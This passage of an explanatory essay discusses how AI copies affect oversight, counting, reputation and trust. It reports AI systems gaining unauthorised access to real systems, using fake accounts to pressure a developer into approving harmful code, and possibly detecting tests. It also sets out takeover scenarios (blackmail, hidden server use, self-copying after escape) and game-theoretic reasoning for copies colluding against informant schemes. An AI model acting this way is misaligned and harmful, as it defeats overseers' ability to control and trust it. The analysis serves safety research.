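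Separation of duties, the rule that whoever requests a payment can't also approve it, works at any speed. It relies on two clerks seldom having the same misconception or reason to cheat. Two instances of one model are more likely to share both, so a person or a different model should approve the payment.

The emergency brake depends more on human speed, because somebody has to decide to use it. Knight's staff spent their 45 minutes looking for the cause. To make the brake useful, a company has to decide beforehand who may stop an agent before anyone knows what is wrong, and add an automatic trigger for anything that could do serious harm within minutes.

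A brake also works better if the model doesn't resist it. Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models, published in September 2026, would require them never to resist correction or shutdown. BNN Bloomberg reports that they would also have to treat any violation of the code as a failure, even if they finished the task. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training and planned for a revised version to guide its models from 2027 (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*).

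Employees also have codes of conduct, but their employers can punish them for violations. Microsoft would depend on training to produce the behaviour and on tests to check whether the training had worked. The company doesn't assume it will succeed, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) includes "loss of control" among the dangers it tracks, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

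The threat of dismissal deters an AI much less than it deters an employee. An instance has no wages or career to lose, so a firm can't put a figure on *L* and work out which violations the threat would deter. A model might have learned to avoid being replaced, but that would be a reason for concern rather than a substitute for a clerk's wish to keep her job. The threat still works on the people and companies involved, because a supplier can lose a contract and a manager who gave an agent too much access can lose her job.

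Managers also learn to trust new staff by watching them closely, which depends on the staff working at human pace. A manager can sit beside a new clerk for a 40-hour week and see how the clerk handles nearly every case. An agent working at 20 times human speed does the same work in two hours. The manager can read the record afterwards, but that takes a week, the time she had hoped to save. How far a good record justifies fewer checks later is a separate question.

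A manager will also find it harder to correct an AI instance than a clerk. She can tell a careless clerk what went wrong and expect the clerk to remember. An instance retains the correction only until its context ends, so to make it last she has to put it into shared notes or further training. If she replaces the instance, the new one will have the same weights and will probably make the same mistake.

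## Can copies be counted as a population or a rival nation?

A manager who replaces a careless clerk gets a different clerk, but if she closes one AI instance and starts another from the same weights, it isn't obvious that she has replaced anybody. It is also unclear how to count many instances. When a model serves a million conversations at once, people may describe it as one AI, a million AIs or a small country, and these descriptions suggest different conclusions about elections, wars and treaties.

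### One AI or a million?

Counting machines doesn't work for AI systems the way counting bodies works for people, because machines and conversations don't correspond one to one. One step of a conversation may run in New York, the next in Texas and a third in California, while each of those machines handles many other conversations. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, considers the search for a physical location a dead end.

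Counting models has problems too. The philosopher David Chalmers objects that a model is an abstract function, which exists even if no machine is running it. He adds that a model doesn't change during a conversation, and that its behavior varies too much between conversations for a single set of beliefs and desires to fit all of them. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors* reports that he compares this entity to an Amazon shopping cart, which is real enough for a customer to fill even though computers around the world maintain it and no single one contains it.

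Chalmers calls this entity a thread. Companies sometimes switch a conversation from one model to another, for example when a question needs longer reasoning. A thread survives the switch because the new model continues from the text of the conversation.

In *Where is the Mind?*, Pierre Beckmann and Patrick Butlin take a different view of switching models mid-conversation. They defend the view that each mind is one model running in one conversation. As a model writes, it draws on stored activations from everything earlier in the conversation, and these can include plans. In one experiment, Claude had to write a line that rhymed with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Researchers found a representation of "rabbit" before Claude had written the first word of its line, which ended with "a starving rabbit". If another model had taken over after the words "His hunger", it would have received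 the text but not the plan, and might have ended the line with "habit". They conclude that a second mind takes over in such a switch. If the same model continues on another machine, it recomputes almost the same activations from the text, including the plan, so they think the original mind can plausibly continue.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch denies that any mind lasts from one step to the next. He argues that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect the steps, which is too little to make a lasting individual. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the activations provide a much richer connection. When Llama 3 70B produces the 101st token of a text, it draws on 64,000 links to the first 100. But Birch could answer that the model can recompute those activations from the transcript, so the transcript and the weights already contain everything that lasts.

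Beckmann and Butlin also propose two ways of counting by persona, a stable character with its own values that a model can adopt. In most conversations the persona is a helpful assistant, but a long discussion of the model's own experience can bring out one that says it is conscious, which Chalmers calls Aura. On the instance-persona view, a conversation that switches from one persona to another contains two minds in succession. On the model-persona view, every conversation in which the same model adopts Aura belongs to the same mind, so someone who lost an account and later brought out Aura in that model again would be talking to the same companion as before.

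In a small experiment, researchers edited the stored activations from a conversation with a model's Aura persona, without changing any of the words, and then asked the model ten times who it was. It called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the edit and a "language model" every time with it. So the persona depends partly on something not in the text, but this doesn't show that each persona is a separate mind. Phineas Gage, a railway worker, had a very different personality after an iron rod went through his brain, and most people still regard him as the same man. A new persona also has access to everything that happened under the old one.

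The choice between these views can change the count greatly. Suppose a company serves a million conversations of 500 steps each on 10,000 machines. In 10,000 conversations the company switches to a second model, and in 20,000 others the first model changes from the assistant to Aura.

| What counts as one AI | Number of AIs |
|---|---|
| A model | 2 |
| A persona of a model, across all conversations | 3 |
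| A machine | 10,000 |
| A thread | 1,000,000 |
| One model in one conversation | 1,010,000 |
| One persona of one model in one conversation | 1,030,000 |
| A single step, if nothing lasts longer | 500,000,000 |

Different purposes can use different rows of the table. A company that wants to know how much work it can get done should count human-equivalent hours, whether people or AI systems do the work. A government that wants to know how many parties it must negotiate with needs a different count, which may be near the top of the table.

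### A grove with one root system

In *The Pando Problem*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit compares AI systems to Pando, a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspen trees in Utah. Each tree seems to be an individual, since cutting it down leaves the others standing. But they all grow from a single root system, and by some estimates the whole grove is the largest organism on Earth, at 6,600 tons. It is also unclear whether a cutting planted elsewhere would still be part of Pando.

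Kulveit thinks the individual in an AI system could be one conversation, one model or a family of successive models with the same name and character. For some purposes it could be all the leading AIs together, since companies train them in similar ways.

Pando shows that identical parts need not count as either one individual or many. But Pando's roots connect its trees, while two instances in separate conversations usually exchange nothing. They are more like cuttings from one tree planted in different fields. A disease that kills one will probably kill the others, but watering one does nothing for the rest. Engineers can connect instances through shared notes or messages, which makes the group more like Pando.

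Kulveit's practical concern is with safety plans that set AIs against each other, for example by having one report another's misconduct. He suggests making your two hands fence with toothpicks. A real fight is hard because the same brain knows what both hands are about to do. Two instances don't share a brain, but each may be able to predict the other unusually well.

### Winning by numbers

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky argues that AIs of merely human ability could defeat humanity because there could be so many of them. He leaves aside whether they would want to. Most warnings about AI defeating humanity instead involve a system far more intelligent than any person.

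His estimate is based on how much more computation it takes to train a model than to run it. Suppose it takes 10³⁰ operations to train an AI that can do anything a person can do remotely, and 10¹⁴ operations a second to run it. The computation used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds (about 300 million years), or 300 million copies for a year. That many copies is over 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces, including reserves, and roughly 6 percent of the world's working-age population.

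The chips would also still exist after the year ended. If training took four months, the same chips could run about 950 million copies at once for as long as somebody paid for the electricity. The result depends heavily on how much computing power each copy is assumed to need. Karnofsky assumes a tenth of the central estimate in the forecast he used. Using that central estimate with the same training run would give only 30 million copies for a year, though he says that using all of the forecast's central assumptions would give more copies than he calculated.

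These copies would have to be able to work independently. A thousand copies may provide only one or two independent opinions, but this matters less when they have different jobs. For example, three hundred million copies could each check a different computer for security flaws, and their thinking alike wouldn't matter. Their similarity would be a bigger problem if their overall plan had a flaw that none of them could see.

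The copies would also need a common aim. Karnofsky assumes one from the start, asking readers to imagine that people have for "some weird reason" built AIs that coordinate to overthrow humanity. Without such an aim, 300 million copies working for thousands of different employers are not an army.

Finally, they would need some control over the physical world. A nation of 300 million people has its own land and food, but the copies would run on chips that somebody else owns and can unplug. Karnofsky accepts that people could attack or shut down the few places that held most of the servers. The copies would therefore need what he calls a headquarters, a property where they could run safely. They might persuade or blackmail people into renting servers for them, or make a company's servers appear to be doing ordinary work. Once safe, they could earn money, build robots and develop weapons.

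Each of these steps seems possible, but the plan depends on secrecy and human helpers as well as numbers. An attack on the servers might not be final, though, because saved copies could replace the lost ones, as in Shulman's superorganisms.

Running fewer copies would not remove the danger. Karnofsky also considers a world where people use only a small part of the available computing power for human-level AI. He borrows Shulman's description of such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single AI that escaped could rent or hack into some of the remaining computing power, copy itself and use its earnings to rent more.

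### A country of geniuses

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a population of millions of instances of one model. Each is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. The instances can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do.

He asks what a national security adviser should think if a real country of 50 million such people appeared in about 2027 and could take ten mental steps for each of ours. Fifty million people thinking ten times as fast would do 500 million human-equivalent hours of thinking every hour. Karnofsky's 300 million copies, running at human speed, would do 300 million. The gap would be larger still if we counted the geniuses' greater ability.

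Amodei expects the outside world to slow this country down. *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an interactive web page about his ideas, lists five limits, as the page explains them:

- Experiments take real time.
- Some problems need data that nobody has yet.
- Some systems are too complex for more intelligence to help much.
- People may resist changes, or their approval may be necessary.
- The laws of physics rule some things out.

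The geniuses also have no bodies. Amodei replies that they could take control of existing robots and self-driving cars or design new ones, and that people already follow instructions from others they have never met.

His imaginary adviser has five worries. The country might be hostile, its inhabitants might work as mercenaries for terrorists, or a dictator might control it. It might also trade peacefully and still put everyone else out of work, or change the world so quickly that other societies became unstable. Only the first worry requires the geniuses to have a hostile aim of their own. They could help terrorists just by following orders, and put people out of work just by being good at their jobs. Someone who thinks an AI rebellion is absurd can therefore still have good reason to worry about the other four.

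But the word "country" suggests a unity that these instances may lack. Most of a country's inhabitants live under its government and laws. Instances of a commercial model work for thousands of customers, some of whom compete with each other. In ordinary use they are more like the staff of an enormous temp agency, and anyone who predicts that they will act as a hostile nation has to explain why they would stop working for their separate clients and start working together. Amodei recognises part of this problem when he says the analogy is imperfect because the geniuses' motives could range from complete obedience to something quite alien.

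### How quickly the numbers change

Human populations grow slowly because children take years to raise. In *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023* (2023), Shulman points out that software can be copied freely, so spending on hardware is what matters. At 1 percent a year, a human population takes about 70 years to double and 700 years to grow a thousandfold. If the world's capacity for running AI agents grows 4.6-fold each year, the number of instances of a fixed model could double every five and a half months and grow a thousandfold in four and a half years.

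The number of copies of one model can also change without any new hardware, because a company can replace an old model with a new one overnight. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, contrast this with human reproduction, which takes nine months "to produce a drooling baby". They expect economic pressure to favour frequent replacement. A count of AI instances might therefore be useless after a month, while a national census is still informative after ten years.

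### Votes, incomes and births

Instances don't need to be conscious to do work or fight a war. But Shulman and Bostrom argue that if some digital minds had moral status, meaning that their interests mattered for their own sake, some familiar principles of equality would be hard to apply.

Suppose a town has 10,000 voters, and a digital mind with the right to vote costs $1 an hour to run. Anyone with a little over $10,000 could create a majority for an hour on election day. One vote per adult works well among humans partly because no politician can manufacture voters. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either change the rule of one vote per person or regulate the creation of minds.

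Shulman and Bostrom point out that humans would probably change the rule of one vote per person if they could make exact duplicates of themselves. Someone who made 999 copies might have to share one vote with them, a thousandth each, so that nobody could gain votes by copying. But if the copies lived apart for twenty years and came to disagree about everything, sharing one vote would seem unfair. With AI, it is also unclear what should count as one voter. If each conversation had a vote, a user could create a voter by opening a new window, and if each model had one, a company could gain votes by training slightly different models.

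A basic income, which pays everyone the same amount, raises a similar problem. Suppose a country of 100 million people can spend $1 trillion a year on it, or $10,000 each. If 900 million digital minds join the scheme, everyone gets $1,000. A person can't live on that, but a digital mind that cost $100 a year to run would get ten times what it needed.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* replies that equal treatment doesn't require equal payments. Disabled people often receive benefits that others don't, and few consider this unfair. In the example, the country could give each person $10,000 and each digital mind $100, at a total cost of $1.09 trillion. But if there were 90 billion digital minds, their payments alone would cost $9 trillion. Paying according to need accounts for different living costs but doesn't solve the problem of unlimited copying.

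Shulman and Bostrom therefore expect some limit on reproduction. They imagine people who could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, and think societies would soon restrict the machine's use. A government could issue a limited number of permits or require parents to deposit enough money to support each child. In the example, a deposit covering fifty years of a digital mind's running costs would be $5,000. For people, such rules would violate a freedom many consider basic. The case for applying them to digital minds rests on how fast those minds could multiply, so it would be much weaker for a digital mind that could have only one child every few decades.

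Another of these objections is that Shulman and Bostrom confuse how efficiently each mind uses resources with how many minds there are. They define a "super-beneficiary" as a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being, and they list rapid reproduction as one way to create such beings. But a billion digital minds could have a very large claim as a group even if each used resources no more efficiently than a person does. This criticism of the definition is fair, but it hardly weakens the arguments about votes and basic income, because those depend on the number of minds rather than on how much each one enjoys its share.

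Another critic thinks the whole approach is too human. *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* imagines an election campaign that trains AIs to argue for its candidate online. After the candidate loses, the AIs keep posting, and even call for research into time travel so that people can go back and support him. The critic thinks the mistake was to create minds that want something nobody else wants, and that whether freedom of speech protects their posts is the wrong question, even if the AIs have moral status. Being unable to post might feel to them the way being unable to breathe feels to us.

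One of the two writers replied in the discussion that the *Propositions* were "the wreckage of an abandoned book project". He agreed that analogies probably work poorly in this area, but thought reasoning from first principles might be just as unreliable.

The critic's point is especially important for elections. A limit on copying would stop a party from creating ten thousand supporters, but a company allowed to create only a hundred voters could still decide what all of them wanted. Parents also try to influence their children's politics, but they have much less control over the result.

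### Would copies stay on the same side?

Human rivals are rarely as united as they appear. Soldiers desert, officials sell secrets and allies make peace separately because they have their own lives and families to protect and know different things. An opponent can offer each a different bargain. Whether such bargains would work against copies depends on where the copies' aims come from.

Copies can easily end up opposed when their aims come from their tasks, as when one negotiates for a buyer and another for the seller. They might also compete if each wanted to keep running and there weren't enough chips for all of them.

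Copies would be much harder to divide if training had given them all the same aim for the world, such as keeping a certain government in power. A spy agency can offer a human official money or a safe home abroad, but a copy that cares only about the government's survival has no use for a private reward. An opponent would have to offer something that advanced the aim, and the other copies would want that too.

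Such copies might cooperate even if they couldn't communicate. Suppose a supervisor separates two copies and asks each to inform on the other. Measured by its own aims, each gets 3 points if both stay silent and 1 if both inform. If only one informs, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Informing earns more whatever the other copy does. But Kulveit notes that a copy might treat its choice as evidence of what a similar system will choose. If it thinks the other will make the same choice with probability *q*, it expects 3*q* points from silence and *q* + 5(1 − *q*) from informing. Silence is better when *q* is above 5/7, or about 71 percent.

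Two copies with nearly the same context could easily exceed that figure. The supervisor could reduce their similarity by giving them different information or by using a different model as the informer. Similarity alone doesn't guarantee silence, though, because equally similar copies would both inform if they ignored the connection between their choices.

Similarity also makes a group of copies vulnerable to persuasion. If an appeal to surrender works on 1 percent of soldiers, an army of 1,000 loses about ten of them and keeps fighting. If 1,000 copies in the same situation always respond alike, there is a 1 percent chance that they all surrender, and otherwise none do. An opponent who had stolen the weights could improve its chances by testing thousands of appeals on a private copy, resetting it each time, and sending only one that worked.

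A dictator who orders a human army to fire on a crowd has to worry that some officers will refuse, and a few refusals can encourage others. An army of copies would be more likely to obey or refuse as a whole, and the dictator could find out which in advance.

A real conflict would probably involve several models. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo imagined one to five companies, each running a million copies of its one to three smartest AIs. He said "basically 10 minds" would then decide almost everything. That is a reasonable count of sets of values, but it would badly undercount workers. Ten models with different aims could betray each other and bargain separately, as nations do.

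Many people hope that such rivalry would keep any one AI from taking over. Karnofsky answers that a balance of power among AIs does not help if they are willing to combine against people. Amodei adds that companies train their models with similar methods, which may fail in similar ways, and that most systems may come from very few base models. People could also lose to AIs that never united. Kulveit notes that European explorers, traders and settlers often had no common plan, but together they transformed continents at the expense of the people who already lived there.

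People might prefer to make a deal. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that if digital minds got 99.99 percent of all resources and humans got 0.01 percent, each side might do nearly as well as if it had everything, because the economy would be much larger than today's. *Questions about and Objections* objects that they don't explain why such a small share would be enough for humans. The critic of the *Propositions* likes the bargain but doubts that there is any way to "actually, knowably make that deal".

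Copying adds to that difficulty. A government that signs a treaty can punish citizens who break it. An instance that signs an agreement has no such authority over the others, which won't know about the agreement unless someone tells them, and the next version of the model may have different aims. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that related instances could share responsibilities, much as we hold a person responsible today for what she did last year. The comparison is weaker for instances that were never told about the agreement, because a person can usually remember what she agreed to.

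## Can an AI earn trust through a track record?

A hospital checks a pharmacist's work less often after she has gone twenty years without a serious mistake. Her record is evidence that she is careful and honest. It also gives her something to lose, because one theft might end her career. The hospital can therefore rely on her to some extent even if it is unsure of her character. Copying lets an AI system build up evidence much faster than a person can, but it is unclear whether the system has anything to lose.

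### Reputation among people

Economists study reputation with repeated games, in which the same people deal with each other many times. Suppose a client may hire a bookkeeper for up to 100 jobs. She gains $1,000 if he does a job honestly and loses $4,000 if he cheats, so she would hire him for a single job only if the chance of honest work were at least 80 percent. If she knows he is purely self-interested, she will never hire him. He would cheat on job 100, because he would have no later work to protect. She would therefore not give him job 100, so he would have no reason to be honest on job 99, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier job.

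In 1982, the economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson showed that a small doubt about someone's character can change this completely. They wrote about a firm that fights new competitors to seem tough, but the argument also applies to honesty. Suppose the client thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the bookkeeper is honest by nature. If he isn't, he can still profit by acting as if he were, since one fraud would give him away. In this version of the game, the client will hire him with *n* jobs left if she thinks the chance that he is honest by nature is above 0.8ⁿ. After job 89, eleven jobs remain and the threshold is 8.6 percent, so she will hire him again. After job 90, it would be 10.7 percent, which is above her 10 percent estimate, so job 90 is the first on which he might cheat.

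The client gets 89 honest jobs but learns nothing from them about his character, because he would have done them honestly whatever his character was. Her estimate is still 10 percent. People's good conduct is weaker evidence of their character when they have more to lose.

All this requires the bookkeeper to keep the same name. In 2001, Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed online dealings, where a cheat can return under a new name. If new names are free, people can't safely treat newcomers as well as established traders. Suppose a seller can gain $500 by taking a payment and sending nothing. Newcomers, including honest ones, then have to give up at least $500 before buyers trust them fully, for example by charging $50 less on each of their first ten sales. Friedman and Resnick found that no other arrangement would produce much more cooperation while names stayed free. They suggested charging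 for names, or giving each person a single name they could not replace.

### More evidence in a day than in a career

A pharmacist who checks 100 prescriptions a day, 220 days a year, will have checked 880,000 after 40 years. A model that checks a million a day passes that total on its first day, because the checks made by all its instances count toward one record.

Statisticians use the "rule of three" to estimate how high a failure rate could be when no failures have been seen. If each task fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of *n* tasks in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. So after *n* tasks without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*.

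| Clean tasks so far | The failure rate could still be | At a million tasks a day | At 100 tasks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 failures a day | One every 10 working days |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 failures a day | One every 1,000 working days |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | One every 10 days | One in about 11 careers |

A record that would be excellent for one pharmacist can therefore be far too short for a model that a whole country uses. The model builds up its record faster, but this doesn't make the whole service safer. After *T* clean days at *k* tasks a day, the failure rate could be as high as 3/(*kT*), which allows 3/*T* failures a day whatever the value of *k*. After 300 clean days, the pharmacist and the model could each cause one failure every 100 days. Each patient is still much better off with the model, because the upper limit on the risk to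 any one prescription is 10,000 times lower.

Rare failures matter more the worse they are. RohanS (2026) suggests in *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?* that AI could have more than a 10 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe even if it did roughly what its developers and users intended in the vast majority of cases. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that most of the risk probably came from AIs that consistently pursue large-scale goals nobody intended. If RohanS is right, even a long record on ordinary tasks may be weak evidence of how an AI will behave in the few cases that matter.

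### When the trials are not independent

The rule of three assumes that every task is a new test. Suppose the 3,000 clean tasks were 30 prescriptions that copies had checked 100 times each. If copies treat the same prescription alike, the record covers only 30 cases, and the failure rate on new prescriptions could still be one in ten.

Some flaws also show up in every instance at once, for example when someone changes the layout of a drug database. Pharmacists are unlikely to all make the same mistake on the same day. A model that fails on one task in 1,000 has the same average failure rate as one that fails on every task on one day in 1,000. A hospital can correct scattered errors, but a day on which every check fails could kill many patients. To estimate the risk of such a day, we have to count days instead of tasks. If a model checks a million prescriptions a day for a year without error,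 its record covers 365 million tasks but only 365 days, which is too few to rule out three such days a year.

An AI's measured failure rate can depend heavily on which trials are counted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, a rate of 1 in 47,000. After finding the fourth, it scanned roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found nothing else as serious. Four cases in 481 million is a rate of about 1 in 120 million.

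Most of the extra transcripts came from situations unlike the ones that caused trouble, so the second rate is less reassuring than it looks. All four incidents happened in tests that one outside partner had built. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. A rate meant to show what Claude does in that situation should include only the runs where it arose.

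A clean record is also good evidence only if someone would have noticed the failures. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth incident, which dated from January. Staff found the set in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR. If reviewers notice only one failure in ten, 3,000 apparently clean tasks provide about as much evidence as 300 tasks in which every failure would be noticed, and the failure rate could still be 1 in 100.

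### New versions and new abilities

People change gradually, so a pharmacist's record from last year is a good guide to this year, but a developer can replace an AI model overnight and keep its name. Suppose the old version completed three million tasks without a failure, but there is a 2 percent chance that retraining introduced a flaw that affects one task in 1,000. Based on the old record, the failure rate is at most about one per million tasks. The possible flaw adds an expected 20 failures per million, so most of the risk comes from the chance that the record no longer applies.

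Anthropic relied partly on such records in April 2026, when it assessed Claude Mythos Preview, a model much more capable than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), earlier models were too poor at concealment to hide dangerous goals reliably across so much use, and nobody had seen signs of such goals. The company inferred that its way of building models tends to produce models without dangerous goals, but it gave this argument less weight than before because the jump in ability was larger. Although it called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, meaning the one that behaved most as its developers wanted, it judged the overall risk to be higher than for earlier models.

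Anthropic acknowledged that a model might behave well for months because it had decided it couldn't risk getting caught. Such a model would resemble the self-interested bookkeeper, and we would learn just as little from its clean record. The company thought this very unlikely for Opus 4.6 and weaker models, because a less capable model with the same aim would probably have slipped up somewhere. This argument is reasonable, but it weakens as models get better at hiding things.

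Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, again cites experience with earlier models as evidence about newer ones. It lists as limitations that models may change suddenly as they grow and may recognise tests more often than the company believes. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

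If a clerk has never stolen from a safe she can't open, her record is little evidence of what she would do with the key. Likewise, if models have caused no catastrophe because they couldn't, we can learn little from their record about a model that could. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so a deeper investigation might reach a different conclusion.

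Tests can create high stakes artificially, but a model may behave well because it detects the test. METR (2026) raised this problem in March, in its review of a report on Opus 4.6. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve harmful code. Newer models behaved better, but the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether training had improved them or they had detected the test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that training may simply teach models to do well on the tests that companies report.

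### Who loses when an instance misbehaves?

An instance usually ends when its task does, whether it behaved well or badly. If the operator resets it, it forgets both what it promised and any penalty for breaking that promise, so the penalty can't influence what it does next.

The model could lose something, because its developer might retrain it or withdraw it from use. But a model that cared about this would also have a reason to hide its misconduct.

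The company has a stake because it can lose customers or face lawsuits. That gives it a reason to monitor its models carefully, but also to present the record favourably, and it controls much of the evidence. Anthropic could veto or redact METR's October review, although it redacted nothing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, repeats a critic's complaint that Anthropic had told Congress in a letter that its models' break-ins were best understood as resulting from a configuration error rather than misaligned goals. Anthropic later retreated from the letter, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled the matter better.

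Amodei defends Anthropic's overall record by listing choices that cost it money, including strict safeguards against biological weapons and its support for state AI laws. Costly choices are better evidence of character than cheap ones, because a purely self-interested company would be less likely to make them. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic's choices were costly but thinks other considerations forced it to make several of them. Even if these choices show that the company means well, its models may still behave in ways it didn't intend.

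### Names that agents cannot discard

The company's stake doesn't help if nobody can trace an agent to a company. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, considers an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. The paper proposes giving such an agent specific legal obligations without first settling whether it is conscious. Maritime law already does something similar with ships, which nobody thinks are conscious. If a ship causes damage and its owner is out of reach, a court can seize the ship and sell it to pay the victims.

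People find it hard to escape a bad reputation because they can't easily change their fingerprints or friends. Leibo and colleagues call this "identity friction" and warn that AI agents lack it. An agent under sanctions might copy itself and get new credentials, as some business owners close an indebted company and open another the next day. The agent would lose even less by changing its name than participants in Friedman and Resnick's markets do, because the copy would keep all the original's skills.

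They propose creating the friction artificially, in one of two ways. The first treats each agent as an individual, with a permanent registered identity that it can't transfer and a deposit that it forfeits if it breaks the rules. Someone whose agent had been sanctioned could create new ones only on probation. The second relies on relationships. An agent could do business only as part of an organisation and under a supervisor that had agreed to monitor it. New agents would inherit their creator's reputation, and a supervisor could face penalties for an agent's misconduct.

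Newcomers are trusted less when names are easy to replace, and probation would likewise put honest newcomers at some disadvantage. Inherited reputation would reduce that disadvantage, since a newcomer from a trusted line could start with some trust. It would also make it harder to escape a bad reputation by copying, as long as the registrar can tell where an agent came from. Leibo and colleagues think that the few companies that train large models could help by refusing to serve agents without valid credentials, though that would not stop someone who runs an openly available model on their own computer. They also worry that poor people might sell their identities to AI agents, which is one reason they want identities to be non-transferable.

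A deposit, like a limit on payments, has to account for all the agent's instances together. A deposit of $10,000 is plenty if an agent could steal $500 once, but not if a thousand of its instances could each steal $500 at the same time. A deposit deters an agent only if the agent wants to keep the money, but it can compensate victims either way.

### Sharing a reputation

Bostrom and Shulman suggest that related instances could share a reputation as well as responsibilities, since two instances may be more alike than a person and her younger self. A shared reputation makes good sense as evidence, because if one instance falls for a forged prescription, the pharmacy should expect others to fall for it too. Aviation regulators reason similarly when they ground every aircraft of one design after crashes.

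A shared reputation is less reliable as a deterrent. A member of a family firm may stay honest to protect her relatives' good name. An instance would do the same only if it cared what happened to other instances, and sharing their weights doesn't guarantee that. A fair system would also have to decide how alike two instances must be to share a reputation, which again raises the problem of what counts as one AI.

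Customers might not need to settle that problem before trusting an AI. Loi (2026) argues in *This Is So Claude!* that people may recognise a model's character without knowing which individual, if any, they are talking to. Just as a music lover can recognise David Gilmour's guitar style in a solo she has never heard, a user might recognise how Claude picks out what matters in a question and responds to it. If people could still do this on unfamiliar tasks, without the brand name or Claude's favourite phrases, the best explanation might be that the model has real, stable tendencies. Users could then predict how a new instance would respond, even though it would remember nothing of earlier conversations.

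Loi presents this as a hypothesis and describes how researchers could test it. Even if it is right, recognising an assistant's style is weak grounds for trust. A polite and thoughtful style doesn't prove that an assistant will keep a secret. Another model or a person can imitate Claude's style, so a fraudster could exploit Claude's good reputation.

### When a copy is easier to trust than a person

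An exact copy of an AI can inherit a track record in a way that no person can. A nurse with excellent references may have fallen into debt since her last employer wrote them. With an AI, a computer can calculate a short fingerprint from the model's weights, and the fingerprint will almost certainly change if anyone alters them. If a hospital can check that the fingerprint of the model it is running matches the original, it knows that the instance has the same weights as the instances that earned the record. The hospital still has to control what the instance reads, since a document can contain hidden instructions.

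Good conduct can also be more informative when an AI has nothing to lose. We could learn nothing from the bookkeeper's 89 honest jobs because he was protecting his future work. For an instance that will end this afternoon and remember nothing, every job is like job 100. If it works honestly when cheating would have gone unnoticed, fear for its own future doesn't explain its behavior, and a stable tendency to be honest becomes more likely. The inference is weaker if the model cares about its other instances or about how developers will train it. These motives are easier to test for in a model, which developers can reset, than in a person.

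Resetting an inspector can also make it easier to trust, as in Hanson's safe and Shulman's joint inspection teams. Bostrom and Shulman imagine a digital inspector that examines everything on a private computer, reports only whether it found a crime, and then discards its memories of the inspection. All sides could examine the inspector's published code before agreeing to let it in.

With today's language models, published code would not be enough, because nobody can predict all of a model's behaviour by reading its code and weights. The parties would also have to test the inspector and confirm that the version they tested was the one doing the inspection. Publishing the inspector would also let anyone with something to hide try hiding places on their own copy until they found one it missed.

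## Does copying make an AI easier to study and correct than a person?

Private copies can also help a developer find faults in its own model. The developer can put the model in the same situation ten thousand times from the same saved state, change one word in half of the runs and record what happens inside the network. A psychologist can't do this with a person, who would remember the earlier runs.

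The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope base a general case for optimism on advantages like these. Developers choose all of a model's training data, decide what to reward and change its weights directly, while parents and schools control only a small part of a child's experience and can't adjust her brain directly. Pope adds that developers can spread the cost of this work over every copy, as they do with the cost of training, so spending $50 million to make a model perfectly reliable would be a bargain.

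Carl Shulman puts more emphasis on tests. Developers can put a model in situations where it would think it could get away with misconduct, and can train detectors for signs of lying in its internal activity. If bad motives appear only late in training, he thinks developers may by then have capable AI systems to help them improve these tests. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith also wants to combine behavioural experiments with tools for seeing inside models, though he expects the hardest situations to be those that no experiment can cover.

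### One word changed

A crossover trial is the closest doctors come to testing the same person twice. Each patient takes a drug for some weeks and a placebo for some weeks, in random order, so differences between patients don't distort the result. But the drug has to wear off in between, and the illness has to be much the same in both periods, so a crossover trial can't test an operation that cures people. Psychologists also compare identical twins, but twins have led different lives by the time they are studied. Two copies of a model share everything until the experimenter separates them.

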